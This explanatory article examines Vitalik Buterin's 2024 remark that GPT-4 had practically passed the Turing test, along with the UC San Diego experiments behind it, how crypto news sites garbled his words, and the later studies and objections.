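# Vitalik Buterin's 2024 claim that AI had passed the Turing test

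## What did Buterin say about GPT-4 and the Turing test?

In mid-May 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote on social media that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had for practical purposes passed the Turing test. The test checks whether someone conversing by text with a machine can tell it from a person. Buterin was commenting on *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), a preprint that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had just posted. After a five-minute conversation, participants in their experiment judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. Crypto news sites picked up Buterin's comments, a few informal sentences, within about a day, and several printed something rather different from what he had written.

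### Background

Buterin is a Russian-born Canadian programmer who set out the design of Ethereum in 2013, when he was nineteen, and launched it with several co-founders in 2015. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it can run programs as well as record payments. He does not build AI systems and had no part in the San Diego experiment, but he often writes and speaks about AI, mostly about its risks. The 80,000 Hours interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* covers d/acc, his proposal to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power.

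GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further so that people can converse with it. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and most of the public encountered it through the paid version of the chatbot ChatGPT. By the time Buterin wrote, it was fourteen months old, a long time in this field. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, who predicted on GPT-4's first anniversary that those twelve months would be the slowest for some time to come. Shortly before Buterin's claim, OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-4o, which an OpenAI researcher introduced in a 13 May post reproduced by the newsletter Turing Post. Jones and Bergen had finished their preprint before that announcement, so Buterin's claim concerns the older model.

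The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published in the journal *Mind*. At the time, a computer could take up a whole room (Bawagan, 2021, *The Turing Test 2.0*). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth answering, so he replaced it with what he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

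Researchers now usually leave out the man and the woman from Turing's original game. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and picks the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and judges whether it is a human or an AI. Jones and Bergen ran a two-party test in 2024. Their laboratory later used the three-party form, and interrogators judged a newer model, GPT-4.5, to be the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

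Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would make the right identification at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. The conversations in San Diego were the same length. Turing meant the 70% as a forecast for around the year 2000 and never set a passing score, though later writers have often taken it to mean that a machine passes if it fools people at least 30% of the time. Anyone who claims that a machine has passed therefore has to choose a standard, and Buterin used his own.

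### What he wrote

Jones and Bergen's preprint is dated 9 May 2024, a date that also appears in Slashdot's *GPT-4 Has Passed the Turing Test, Researchers Claim*. It drew wider attention on 15 May, when Jones announced it on X. *A new era for ChatGPT?*, an article on a weather site, reproduces the announcement, in which Jones wrote that "on some interpretations" the result was the most robust evidence so far that any system passes the test. He and Bergen had been less cautious in the abstract of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where they called the result the first robust demonstration that an artificial system passes a two-party test. The researchers had therefore already drawn the conclusion that Buterin reached.

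Buterin reacted within about a day. BlockTempo, a Taiwanese crypto news site, dates his posts to 16 May, and Mourya (2024), in *AI tokens see explosive gains*, had reported them on the trading site FXStreet by 11:28 that day. The evening of the 15th in the Americas is already the 16th in Taipei, so he could have posted on either date.

The fullest record of his words is a Cointelegraph article that survives as a repost, CryptoEazy's *Vitalik Buterin says GPT-4 has passed the Turing Test*. In the first of its three quoted passages, Buterin wrote that the result made people's ability to tell a human from a bot "basically a coin flip". He was presumably referring to the 54% figure, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

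That figure alone does not support the conclusion, because it covers only the conversations with GPT-4. Interrogators who judged GPT-4 human half the time but recognised nearly every real person would be doing much better than chance. Buterin immediately corrected himself in brackets, writing "Ok not quite", because people judged humans to be human 66% of the time, against 54% for bots. He added that "a 12% difference is tiny".

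Buterin's figure of 66% for humans is slightly off. The preprint reports 67%, which makes the gap thirteen percentage points. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the same laboratory's previous study, found that humans passed 66% of the time and the best version of GPT-4 49.7%. Buterin may have taken the number from there, or he may have misremembered. The one-point difference doesn't affect his argument.

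The end of the bracketed remark matters more because it gives Buterin's standard: "in any real-world setting that basically counts as passing". He conceded that interrogators could tell GPT-4 from humans to some degree, but held that the difference was too small to matter outside a laboratory. This standard is practical but vague. "Any real-world setting" could include both a stranger's passing remark in a comment thread and a week of correspondence with someone who wants money. In the quoted posts, Buterin doesn't argue that five minutes of chat with a paid or volunteer participant can represent all such settings.

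Cointelegraph's reporter described the standard differently, saying that for Buterin a system passes if it fools more than half of the people it talks to. None of the quoted passages contains that rule, and it can give different verdicts from the standard he used. Suppose interrogators had recognised real people 95% of the time. GPT-4, at 54%, would still pass under the reporter's rule, but it would fail under Buterin's reasoning because a 41-point gap isn't tiny. Buterin was comparing the machine with people, and the halfway mark came up only in the loose remark about the coin.

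In the third passage, a reply to a commenter on his post, Buterin called the Turing test "by far the single most famous socially accepted milestone" for when AI becomes, in his cruder wording, a serious matter. He added that "it's good to remind ourselves that the milestone has now been crossed". He based the test's importance on its fame and social acceptance, and did not write that it measures thought or that GPT-4 thinks. In his first post he had qualified the claim with "basically", but he dropped that hedge in the reply.

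### Farcaster or X?

Contemporary reports mostly suggest that Buterin posted the three passages above on Farcaster, although people often say he made the claim on X. Cointelegraph credited its image of the post to his Farcaster account and called the post a "cast", the network's own term. BlockTempo also names Farcaster. Farcaster is a decentralised social network where users register their identities on a blockchain and no single company holds all the accounts. It was popular with Ethereum developers, and Buterin posted there regularly.

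The FXStreet story is the exception. Mourya named Farcaster in the summary, but wrote further down that Buterin had joined a debate on X, where he cited Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk. Mourya quoted Buterin as saying that "this counts as GPT4 passing the Turing test", and that it was still an important update that it had taken until GPT-4 to pass.

It is hard to say whether Buterin wrote those two sentences. Mourya attributes them to him directly, and they agree with his other remarks. But the same story opens by crediting Ord with the view that GPT-4 had passed, then wrongly treats the San Diego experiment as Ord's research. A writer who confused Ord with Jones and Bergen could just as easily have attributed Ord's words to Buterin. Ord's comments on the subject were circulating that week, since ABMedia's *Vitalik* quotes him comparing the test with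 the game of Go. No other report gives the disputed sentences to Buterin. It would be unwise to quote them as his, and little is lost by leaving them out, because his Farcaster posts make the same claim with more of the reasoning.

### Did he say that nobody had noticed?

Buterin's reported words show that he thought AI had already passed the Turing test, but not that he said the world had hardly noticed, as is commonly claimed. He said that it is good to remind ourselves of the milestone, which presumably means he believed we might otherwise forget it or fail to take it in, but he is not reported as complaining that people had ignored it. ABMedia, whose English text is a rough translation, reports him as saying that it is best always to remember that the world has passed the milestone. This wording is somewhat more solemn than the original, but it doesn't mention a lack of notice either.

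The timing also makes the stronger reading less likely, because Buterin was writing about a day after Jones's announcement, too early for anybody to know how much attention the result would get. It later got a fair amount. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, discussed it on 21 May in *Did AI Just Pass the Turing Test?* (2024), and Slashdot readers were arguing over a Live Science report on it in mid-June. The reception may still seem muted for something people had awaited since 1950, but Buterin is not on record as saying so in these posts.

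### How the crypto press changed the claim

The most widespread error is the claim that participants mistook GPT-4 for a human 56% of the time. The figure in the preprint is 54%. Cointelegraph reported 56%, though it quoted Buterin giving the correct figure a few paragraphs later. BlockTempo repeated both figures, and CoinGabbar (2024) printed only the wrong one.

Translated reports added further errors. BlockTempo reported that Buterin compared a 66% chance that people take a human for a human with a 54% chance that they take a human for a bot, which is impossible because the two would add up to 120%. ABMedia described the 54% as the share of correct identifications, but it is the share of conversations with GPT-4 in which interrogators mistook it for a human. Buterin's slang for AI having become a serious matter was also translated as AI being "no longer useless", which understated the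 milestone.

Other outlets made the remark sound more authoritative than it was. Binance's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Acknowledges GPT-4 AI Model's Success in Turing Test* (2024), a short item that the cryptocurrency exchange took from the news service Odaily, had him "confirm" that GPT-4 had passed. Buterin was giving his opinion of a study he had read and was in no position to confirm its result. The item includes neither a quotation nor the 66% and 54% figures, so it omits his qualification. CoinGabbar went further, quoting Buterin as calling the system incredible and saying that it can fool anyone. The quotation appears in no other report and does not sound like Buterin, who had just written "ok not quite" and is unlikely to have claimed that GPT-4 could fool anyone. CoinGabbar also speculated that he might be thinking of working with OpenAI, with no evidence beyond the praise.

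Mourya drew the largest inference, writing that Buterin had thereby accepted GPT-4 as "equivalent to human intelligence". Nothing Buterin posted amounts to that claim. People may struggle to tell a machine from a person in a short chat even if the machine can't do other things that people can. Cointelegraph avoided this mistake by distinguishing passing the test from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and stating that GPT-4 was not AGI. However, it weakened the point by defining general intelligence so strictly that no human would have it either.

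Mourya's headline also tied the claim to "explosive gains" in AI tokens, which are cryptocurrencies issued by projects that combine blockchains with AI. Several of them, including Fetch, The Graph and Bittensor, had risen by more than 10% in 24 hours. But in the story, Mourya describes these gains as the extension of an existing rally and lists two other causes, the announcement of GPT-4o and news of an agreement between Apple and OpenAI. GPT-4o had come out on 13 May, two or three days before Buterin posted. His remarks may have encouraged some buyers, but the rise had begun before he posted, and Mourya offered no evidence of an effect, such as a jump in prices at the hour of the posts.

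## Does the UC San Diego experiment support "basically a coin flip"?

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its conversations and judged people to be human in 67% of theirs. Buterin's claim is based on these two pass rates, and how strongly they support it depends on how Jones and Bergen measured them.

### The experiment

Jones and Bergen registered their predictions in February 2024, before running the experiment. They expected people to spot ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, but to do no better than chance against GPT-4. As they describe in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, they recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them at random into five groups. One group served as the human witnesses and tried to persuade an interrogator that they were human. Each of the other four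 groups questioned one kind of witness: a person, GPT-4, OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, or ELIZA. Everybody played once. The researchers excluded 39 people, most of whom had used the website before, leaving 100 or 101 conversations for each kind of witness.

The screen looked like a messaging app. The interrogator wrote first, then the two took turns. Neither could paste text or send more than 300 characters at a time. After five minutes, or sooner if they had made up their mind, the interrogator chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence and gave a reason.

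The researchers gave GPT-4 a long persona prompt, which instructed it to play a sassy youngster who types in lower case, misspells words, swears now and then and is bad at maths. The prompt also included recent news, such as the result of that month's Super Bowl, along with a common American first name, a city and the local time, so that the model could answer ordinary questions about its day. Instant replies would have given the model away, so the researchers' software delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus some time for reading and thinking. A thirty-character reply took ten seconds or more. GPT-3.5 had the same prompt and delays.

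Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators were simply credulous. If they had been, ELIZA would have done about as well as GPT-4. But interrogators judged ELIZA to be human only 22% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5 and 54% for GPT-4. They also don't seem to have been guessing about GPT-4, since those who judged it human were 73% confident on average.

### Two criteria for passing

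The figure for GPT-4 is imprecise because it comes from only 100 conversations. From their data, Jones and Bergen calculated a 95% probability that the true pass rate lies between 44% and 63% (a 95% credible interval), and 50% is well within that range. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 54 times or more in about a quarter of attempts.

The researchers registered in advance that GPT-4 would pass if its pass rate was statistically indistinguishable from 50% and ELIZA's was clearly below 50%. They needed the ELIZA condition because a tiny experiment, or one full of bored participants, would find no difference from 50% for any witness. The interval for ELIZA's pass rate ran from 15% to 31%, so the interrogators could evidently recognise a poor imitation, and GPT-4 passed.

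A stricter criterion requires interrogators to judge the machine human as often as they judge people human. GPT-4 fell 13 percentage points short. Jones and Bergen report that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), meaning a gap at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time if interrogators were equally likely to judge GPT-4 and people human.

That p-value looks like a mistake, though. The pass rates and group sizes imply that interrogators judged 68 of 101 people and 54 of 100 GPT-4 witnesses to be human. A standard comparison of those counts gives a z-score (the size of the gap in standard errors) of 1.93 and a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The preprint's z-score of 2.417 is exactly what the same calculation gives for people against GPT-3.5, so the researchers may have reported the result of the wrong comparison.

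The slip makes little difference to the conclusion, because Jones and Bergen had found a similar gap in their much larger exploratory study of 2023. Interrogators in that study judged people to be human in 66% of 793 conversations, and GPT-4, with almost the same persona, in 49.7% of 855. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference in so many conversations, so the gap is very probably real, and GPT-4 fails the stricter criterion.

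The stricter criterion is also the better one for a two-party test. Jones and Bergen preferred 50%, or chance, as the benchmark, but the interrogators called real people human two-thirds of the time. If GPT-4 had been indistinguishable from a person, they would have called it human just as often. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that Turing's own question was also comparative.

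In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen raised a fair objection to comparing the machine with humans, since the machine has to deceive while humans need only be honest. This matters if the test is supposed to measure ability, but it matters much less for Buterin's claim, which was about whether people can tell the difference, whatever the reason.

GPT-3.5 also complicates the claim, because it too passed by the preregistered criterion. The researchers had predicted that GPT-4 would beat it, but the four-point difference between them was well within the range of chance (p = 0.619), so the data do not single out GPT-4 as the model that passed. GPT-3.5's result is a little odd, because it scored only 14% with a very similar persona in 2023. But that figure comes from just 28 conversations, and the 2024 experiment used a newer version of the model and paid participants. Any of these could explain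 some of the increase.

### How often would an interrogator be right?

To compare the results with Buterin's coin flip, suppose interrogators question 100 people and 100 copies of GPT-4, one at a time. At the rates in the experiment, they correctly call 67 of the people human and 46 of the GPT-4 witnesses AI. They are right 113 times in 200, or 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

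In general, with equal numbers of people and machines, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the two pass rates. A gap of thirteen points therefore puts interrogators only six and a half points above the coin. The same calculation for the other machines gives these figures:

| Machine witness | Machine judged human | All verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right | "AI" verdicts that are right |
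|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54% | 56.5% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 58.5% | 57% | 60% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 72.5% | 75% | 70% |

A single verdict is very weak evidence when the machine is GPT-4. Interrogators call 121 of the 200 witnesses human, and 67 of those 121, or about 55%, are human. The chance that a witness was human was 50% before the conversation, so five minutes of questioning raised it by about five percentage points.

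Verdicts of "AI" are even less useful if bots are rarer than in the experiment. If 100 of 1,000 strangers online were bots as good as GPT-4, and people judged the strangers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would call 343 of them AI. Only 46 of those 343 would be bots, so almost nine in ten would be human.

Buterin's approximation was good, measured by how often people get the answer right. He called the gap between the pass rates tiny, and by this measure it is small. Someone trying to tell whether one particular stranger is a machine would learn little more from a short chat than from a coin flip, though anyone who could bet on thousands of such verdicts at even odds would do very well.

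Given the sample size, the 2024 data are consistent with an accuracy between about 50% and 63%. The larger 2023 study gives 58%, with a range of roughly 56% to 61%, so the true accuracy for GPT-4 with this persona is probably a little above the 56.5% in the worked example.

Accuracy also varied with how people questioned the witnesses. Most interrogators in 2024 relied on small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Over all four kinds of witness they were right about 60% of the time, but those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, and those who asked about human experiences 75%. Jones and Bergen warn that these are only correlations, since better interrogators may choose better questions. Still, a coin flip describes a typical participant, and some people may well have done better. Participants who said they understood language models well were no more accurate than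 the rest.

### How much depends on the persona

The persona prompt came out of the 2023 study, in which Jones and Bergen tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings with volunteers who played the game on a public website. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 49.7% with the best, while ELIZA's was 22%. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Jones and Bergen had reported a best rate of 41%, compared with 63% for people, so GPT-4's score rose within months although the underlying model was the same.

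One crude change, telling the model to make more spelling and grammar mistakes, generally raised its pass rate, in one case from 35% to 50%. The effects of other changes were hard to predict. Jones and Bergen produced the winning prompt by editing an earlier one, which had scored 39%, to make the model slightly less informal, but similar edits to other prompts did not help.

Picking the best of many prompts tends to overstate how well the winner works, because part of its lead may be luck. A good reason to trust the 2024 experiment is that the researchers slightly changed the winning prompt and tested it on new people. If luck had explained most of the prompt's earlier success, the pass rate would have fallen, but it was 54%.

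So the claim that GPT-4 passed applies to GPT-4 with a prompt carefully written to make it seem human. ChatGPT in 2024 would not have fooled an ordinary user for long, if only because it would have admitted to being an AI. This weakens Buterin's claim less than it may seem, because anyone who wants to pass a bot off as a person can write a prompt, and the successful one was about a page of plain English.

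### Later models

Over the next two years the San Diego researchers repeated the experiment with newer models, and the results moved in Buterin's favour. The June 2025 version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, which added Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor as authors, includes a second experiment on undergraduates. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same persona, and students judged it to be human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. With equal numbers of each, the students would be right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o met the stricter criterion that GPT-4 had failed. The researchers still added Jones's earlier hedge, "on some interpretations", to their abstract.

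*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones) reports that the 111 students played 616 games against people, ELIZA and GPT-4o with nine different prompts. They were right 64% of the time overall, because ELIZA and GPT-4o with the weaker prompts were still fairly easy to identify. Fifty other students then read transcripts of the conversations. They judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it had the successful persona, but only 30% of the time when its prompt merely told it to persuade the interrogator that it was human. An earlier paper, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that readers of the 2023 transcripts judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people. These results are relevant to Buterin's phrase about real-world settings, since most people who come across a bot on social media read its posts without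 asking it anything.

A three-party test removes the ambiguity about the 50% mark, because an interrogator who can't tell the two witnesses apart will be right half the time, however trusting or suspicious they are. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen. The work first appeared in 2025 and was published in a journal in May 2026. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of its games, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, a Meta model, 56% of the time.

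Both models had a persona, this time an introverted young person steeped in internet culture. Without it, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. GPT-4o, which the researchers tried only without a persona, won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA's 23%. The form of the test differs, so this result is not exactly comparable with GPT-4o's 77% among students, but the missing persona probably explains most of the drop.

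A newer experiment in the same paper addresses the complaint that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen had 205 more people talk for fifteen minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before and still picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time. They picked ELIZA 17% of the time, less often than before.

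GPT-4, the model Buterin wrote about, was not included in these three-party tests and might have failed them. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) disputes that language models pass the Turing test at all. In its own three-party test, interrogators correctly identified a model of GPT-4's generation more than 90% of the time.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the most recent model in any of these experiments, in Finnish. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Judges put each question to both a person and the model and saw the two answers side by side. They had no time limit and usually took between 30 and 90 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were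 right, 16 wrong and 3 too uncertain to count. Judges who relied on style did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

Segersven and Henttonen had GPT-5.2 write its own instructions instead of giving it a persona. They gave it the description of the experiment that the human participants had received, and added only a rule to keep its answers about as long as the human's. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen had said that the models in his own study could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. GPT-5.2 apparently could work it out. However, Segersven and Henttonen's experiment had no weak baseline like ELIZA, and with only 36 verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be close to two in three.

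Researchers have also begun to set harder tasks. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one co-author, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on 20 of the co-author's friends and colleagues. When these people chatted with both, they picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. That is better than a coin flip, but with so few rounds it could easily be luck.

Human judges still do better than chance in spoken conversation. In the experiment reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), they were right about 73% of the time, roughly as often as the San Diego interrogators would be if the machine were ELIZA. Buterin wrote of "any real-world setting", which includes telephone calls, and "basically a coin flip" describes those poorly even for systems newer than GPT-4.

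## What are the objections, and how well does the claim stand up to them?

Few direct replies to Buterin are on record. According to the Cointelegraph article that CryptoEazy reposted, he wrote his line about the famous milestone in response to commentary on his first post, but none of the press reports quotes that commentary. Judging by his answer, someone had asked why the test should matter.

Cointelegraph's reporter also cautioned that passing the test is not AGI, called the test nebulous and without any real technical basis, and pointed out that scientists don't agree on whether machines can think or how to measure it. BlockTempo repeated the caveat about AGI but muddled it by saying that both AGI and any system that passes the test can "think".

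Most critics were writing about the San Diego experiments or the Turing test in general, and did not mention Buterin. How much their objections count against him depends on which of three claims they target: that people can't reliably spot the machine in a short chat, that the machine is therefore intelligent, or that AI has reached a famous public milestone. In his reported posts, Buterin makes the claims about detection and the milestone, but not the one about intelligence, which critics attack most.

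### Was the test too easy?

In the 2024 experiment, ordinary people had five minutes to question a single witness, and critics think a proper test would be harder to pass. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* (2025) that fooling many people some of the time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours".

Temtsin and colleagues complained that nobody had followed Turing's instructions rigorously, and set out to do so at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Each interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. Interrogators could talk for as long as they liked, then labelled one laptop "human" and the other "computer". For comparison, the researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. They ran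 37 rounds of each game.

GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed the test. All but one of the 37 interrogators identified the computer, while only 16 of 37 identified the man, about as many as guessing would give. Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes.

It is less clear why the model did so badly. Temtsin and colleagues attribute the better results in other studies to the five-minute limit, but they found no significant link between the length of a game and the chance of a right answer. Only one verdict in the games involving a computer was wrong, so their data could hardly have shown such a link. In the San Diego laboratory's later fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 still beat the real person more often than not, which also suggests that time matters less than they think.

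The Canterbury prompt is a likelier explanation. It called for grammatical errors, but also for formal language, replies of no more than two sentences and few questions in return. In San Diego, an informal tone was among the most common reasons interrogators gave for judging a witness human. The Canterbury prompt also included an instruction to wait before replying, which a language model can't do by itself, so unless the software added a delay, speed alone could have given the model away. The model also claimed to be a student at the interrogators' own university, so a question about the campus might have exposed it. The experiment shows that GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt, but not how the San Diego persona would have done under the same conditions.

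Turing's remarks give the critics only partial support. Temtsin and colleagues are right that he put no time limit on the game and that the five minutes come from his forecast. But the forecast was about an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he said that the judges should not be experts on machines. Temtsin and colleagues accordingly excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the game they ran with a computer. Marcus's requirement of a trained judge is therefore stricter than Turing's. In 1952 Turing also described a version in which a jury questions one witness, so the two-party test has a precedent in his work. He did expect the test to be hard, and thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed.

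People who argue about this often have different tests in mind. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the GPT-4.5 result, one commenter at first refused to accept that AI had passed, and wanted a much stricter version of the test. They had tried the San Diego game online and identified the machine within two questions by asking how many words the question contained, which the machine miscounted. After another commenter quoted Turing's forecast, the sceptic conceded: "I guess it has!" The sceptic still thought the stricter test was a better sign of AGI, which is reasonable and doesn't contradict Buterin's posts.

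The claim about detection depends on how the experiment compares with ordinary life. Someone who gets a message from a stranger seldom has a real person to compare the sender with, and usually isn't looking for a machine. Jones and Bergen argued in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that their participants were on the alert, so people elsewhere are probably easier to deceive. If anything, then, the test was harder for GPT-4 than a brief everyday encounter would be. But the critics are right that Buterin claimed too much with "any real-world setting", because that also includes long correspondence and questioning by somebody who knows GPT-4's weaknesses, and the experiment tested neither.

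### Does the test only measure gullibility?

Marcus's main objection is that the Turing test measures how easily people are fooled rather than intelligence. He has argued this for over a decade, and his favourite example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine. In 2014 the University of Reading held a competition for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death and announced that Goostman had passed, using the 30% mark that some people read into Turing's forecast. Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* at the time that the program usually couldn't give a sensible answer, and that it then changed the subject, asked a question of its own or made a joke. A judge who thought he was talking to a foreign child could easily excuse this.

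Temtsin and colleagues think the slangy young persona in the San Diego prompt strongly resembles Goostman, and they suspect that the persona explains the pass. They have a point, because both characters give the interrogator an innocent reason for short, evasive or ignorant answers. The resemblance weakens any argument that passing the test shows intelligence, but it doesn't show that interrogators recognized the AI.

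ELIZA is a better check on gullibility, and Marcus has used it against the language models. In 2023, replying to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, he pointed out that ELIZA had beaten GPT-3.5. He was right at the time. *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the figures as 27% for ELIZA and 14% for GPT-3.5. In the 2024 experiment, though, ELIZA finished far behind both language models. Jones and Bergen admit that a critic can always ask for a harder baseline, but ELIZA's poor result refutes the crudest form of the gullibility objection.

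A subtler objection, that interrogators mostly judge manner, does hold up. When Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to explain their verdicts, 43% of the reasons were about linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and another 24% were about social and emotional qualities, such as humour. Only 10% were about knowledge or reasoning. A machine can have a convincing manner without being able to do much else. AEI, the Washington think tank, drew the opposite lesson, writing that the study had identified "true human-level intelligence" as social and emotional persuasiveness. That doesn't follow, because the reasons show only what the interrogators paid attention to, and they may have paid attention to the wrong things.

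Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in the journal *Science* that the test reflects what people assume about intelligence more than it measures intelligence itself (reported in Shein, 2025, *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges*). People used to assume that only a general intelligence could play chess well, and chess programs proved them wrong. Mitchell thinks the same may be true of fluent conversation. In *Beyond Turing* (2024), she also denied that language models had passed the test, and said that people take it "too literally", since Turing meant it as a way of thinking about machine intelligence. That article discusses only the laboratory's 2023 figures, however, so it is not clear that she was rejecting the result Buterin had read.

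The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar comparison, with the game of Go, but to defend the test. According to ABMedia, he argued that people can find a machine's victory at Go interesting without thinking it amounts to intelligence, and that the Turing test is more interesting because a conversation can turn to anything. Adding more single-skill tests, on his account, would not capture that generality. This is a fair argument for the test as Turing imagined it, with interrogators who range widely, but it is weaker for the San Diego version, in which only 13% of interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning.

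Newer work can show how much of a machine's success is due to the judges. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why judges may fail: the human and machine texts may really be alike, or they may differ in ways that the judges miss. The researchers collected written answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. They then showed more than 3,800 human judges pairs of answers, one by a human and one by a model. The judges did better than chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but noticeably worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, and from GPT-4's with 98%. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people were.

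The differences were there, but people missed many of them, much as Marcus and Mitchell would expect. The experiment used written answers rather than live chat, and GPT-4's main giveaways were long replies and a lack of typing errors, both habits that the San Diego persona suppressed. The persona might therefore be harder for a detector to spot. The claim about detection concerns what people can do unaided, so a difference that only software picks up does not refute it. However, a website with good software might spot bots that its users can't.

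There is less disagreement about intelligence than the tone of the debate suggests. Jones and Bergen themselves wrote that passing the test is probably neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence, and at best makes it more likely. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, accepts that behaviour can be evidence of intelligence but asks why that behaviour should be deception, since we don't normally judge people's intelligence by how well they impersonate someone else. These are good reasons not to infer that GPT-4 thinks like a person, but Buterin didn't infer that in his reported posts.

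### Was the milestone worth marking?

Buterin defended the milestone on the grounds that people know it and accept it. The Turing test had that kind of importance even if it measures intelligence badly. People had long treated something close to Buterin's coin flip as an achievement worth paying for. From the early 1990s until 2019, the annual Loebner Prize competition invited chatbots to try to pass for human, with a $25,000 silver medal on offer for any program that convinced half the jury. The judges never declared that one had passed.

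Goostman is still an awkward precedent, because its result in 2014 was also announced as a milestone in computing history and, as Marcus observes, hardly anyone now remembers the program. Such a milestone may not matter much. But the 2014 organisers set a low bar and had no controlled comparison like the one Jones and Bergen ran ten years later, so Buterin had much better evidence that AI had passed the test.

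Turing also expected public opinion to change. The Paris Review's *Bad Connection* quotes his prediction that people would come to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", but this has not come true. In October 2025, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met at the Royal Society in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that they wanted to retire the test, largely because people are so easy to fool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that the half-life of Turing's paper should be fairly short.

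Marcus, who was also there, conceded that language models "pretty arguably" do pass, and said this is a large part of why society is betting so heavily on AGI being close. If he is right, the milestone has the influence on society that Buterin attributed to it. But Buterin thought the public should keep the milestone in mind because it shows that AI has become a serious matter, whereas Marcus thinks it leads people to trust machines and companies that don't deserve it.

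This objection does the most damage to Buterin's position. The test is famous because people believe that it detects thinking, so a reminder that AI has passed will spread that belief unless it comes with a warning. His reported posts contain no such warning, and Mourya's story shows how quickly a reader could conclude that AI thinks. The belief has also outlasted the test's use as a benchmark. José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors argued in *Science* that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI and superintelligence. Their argument is reported in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University.

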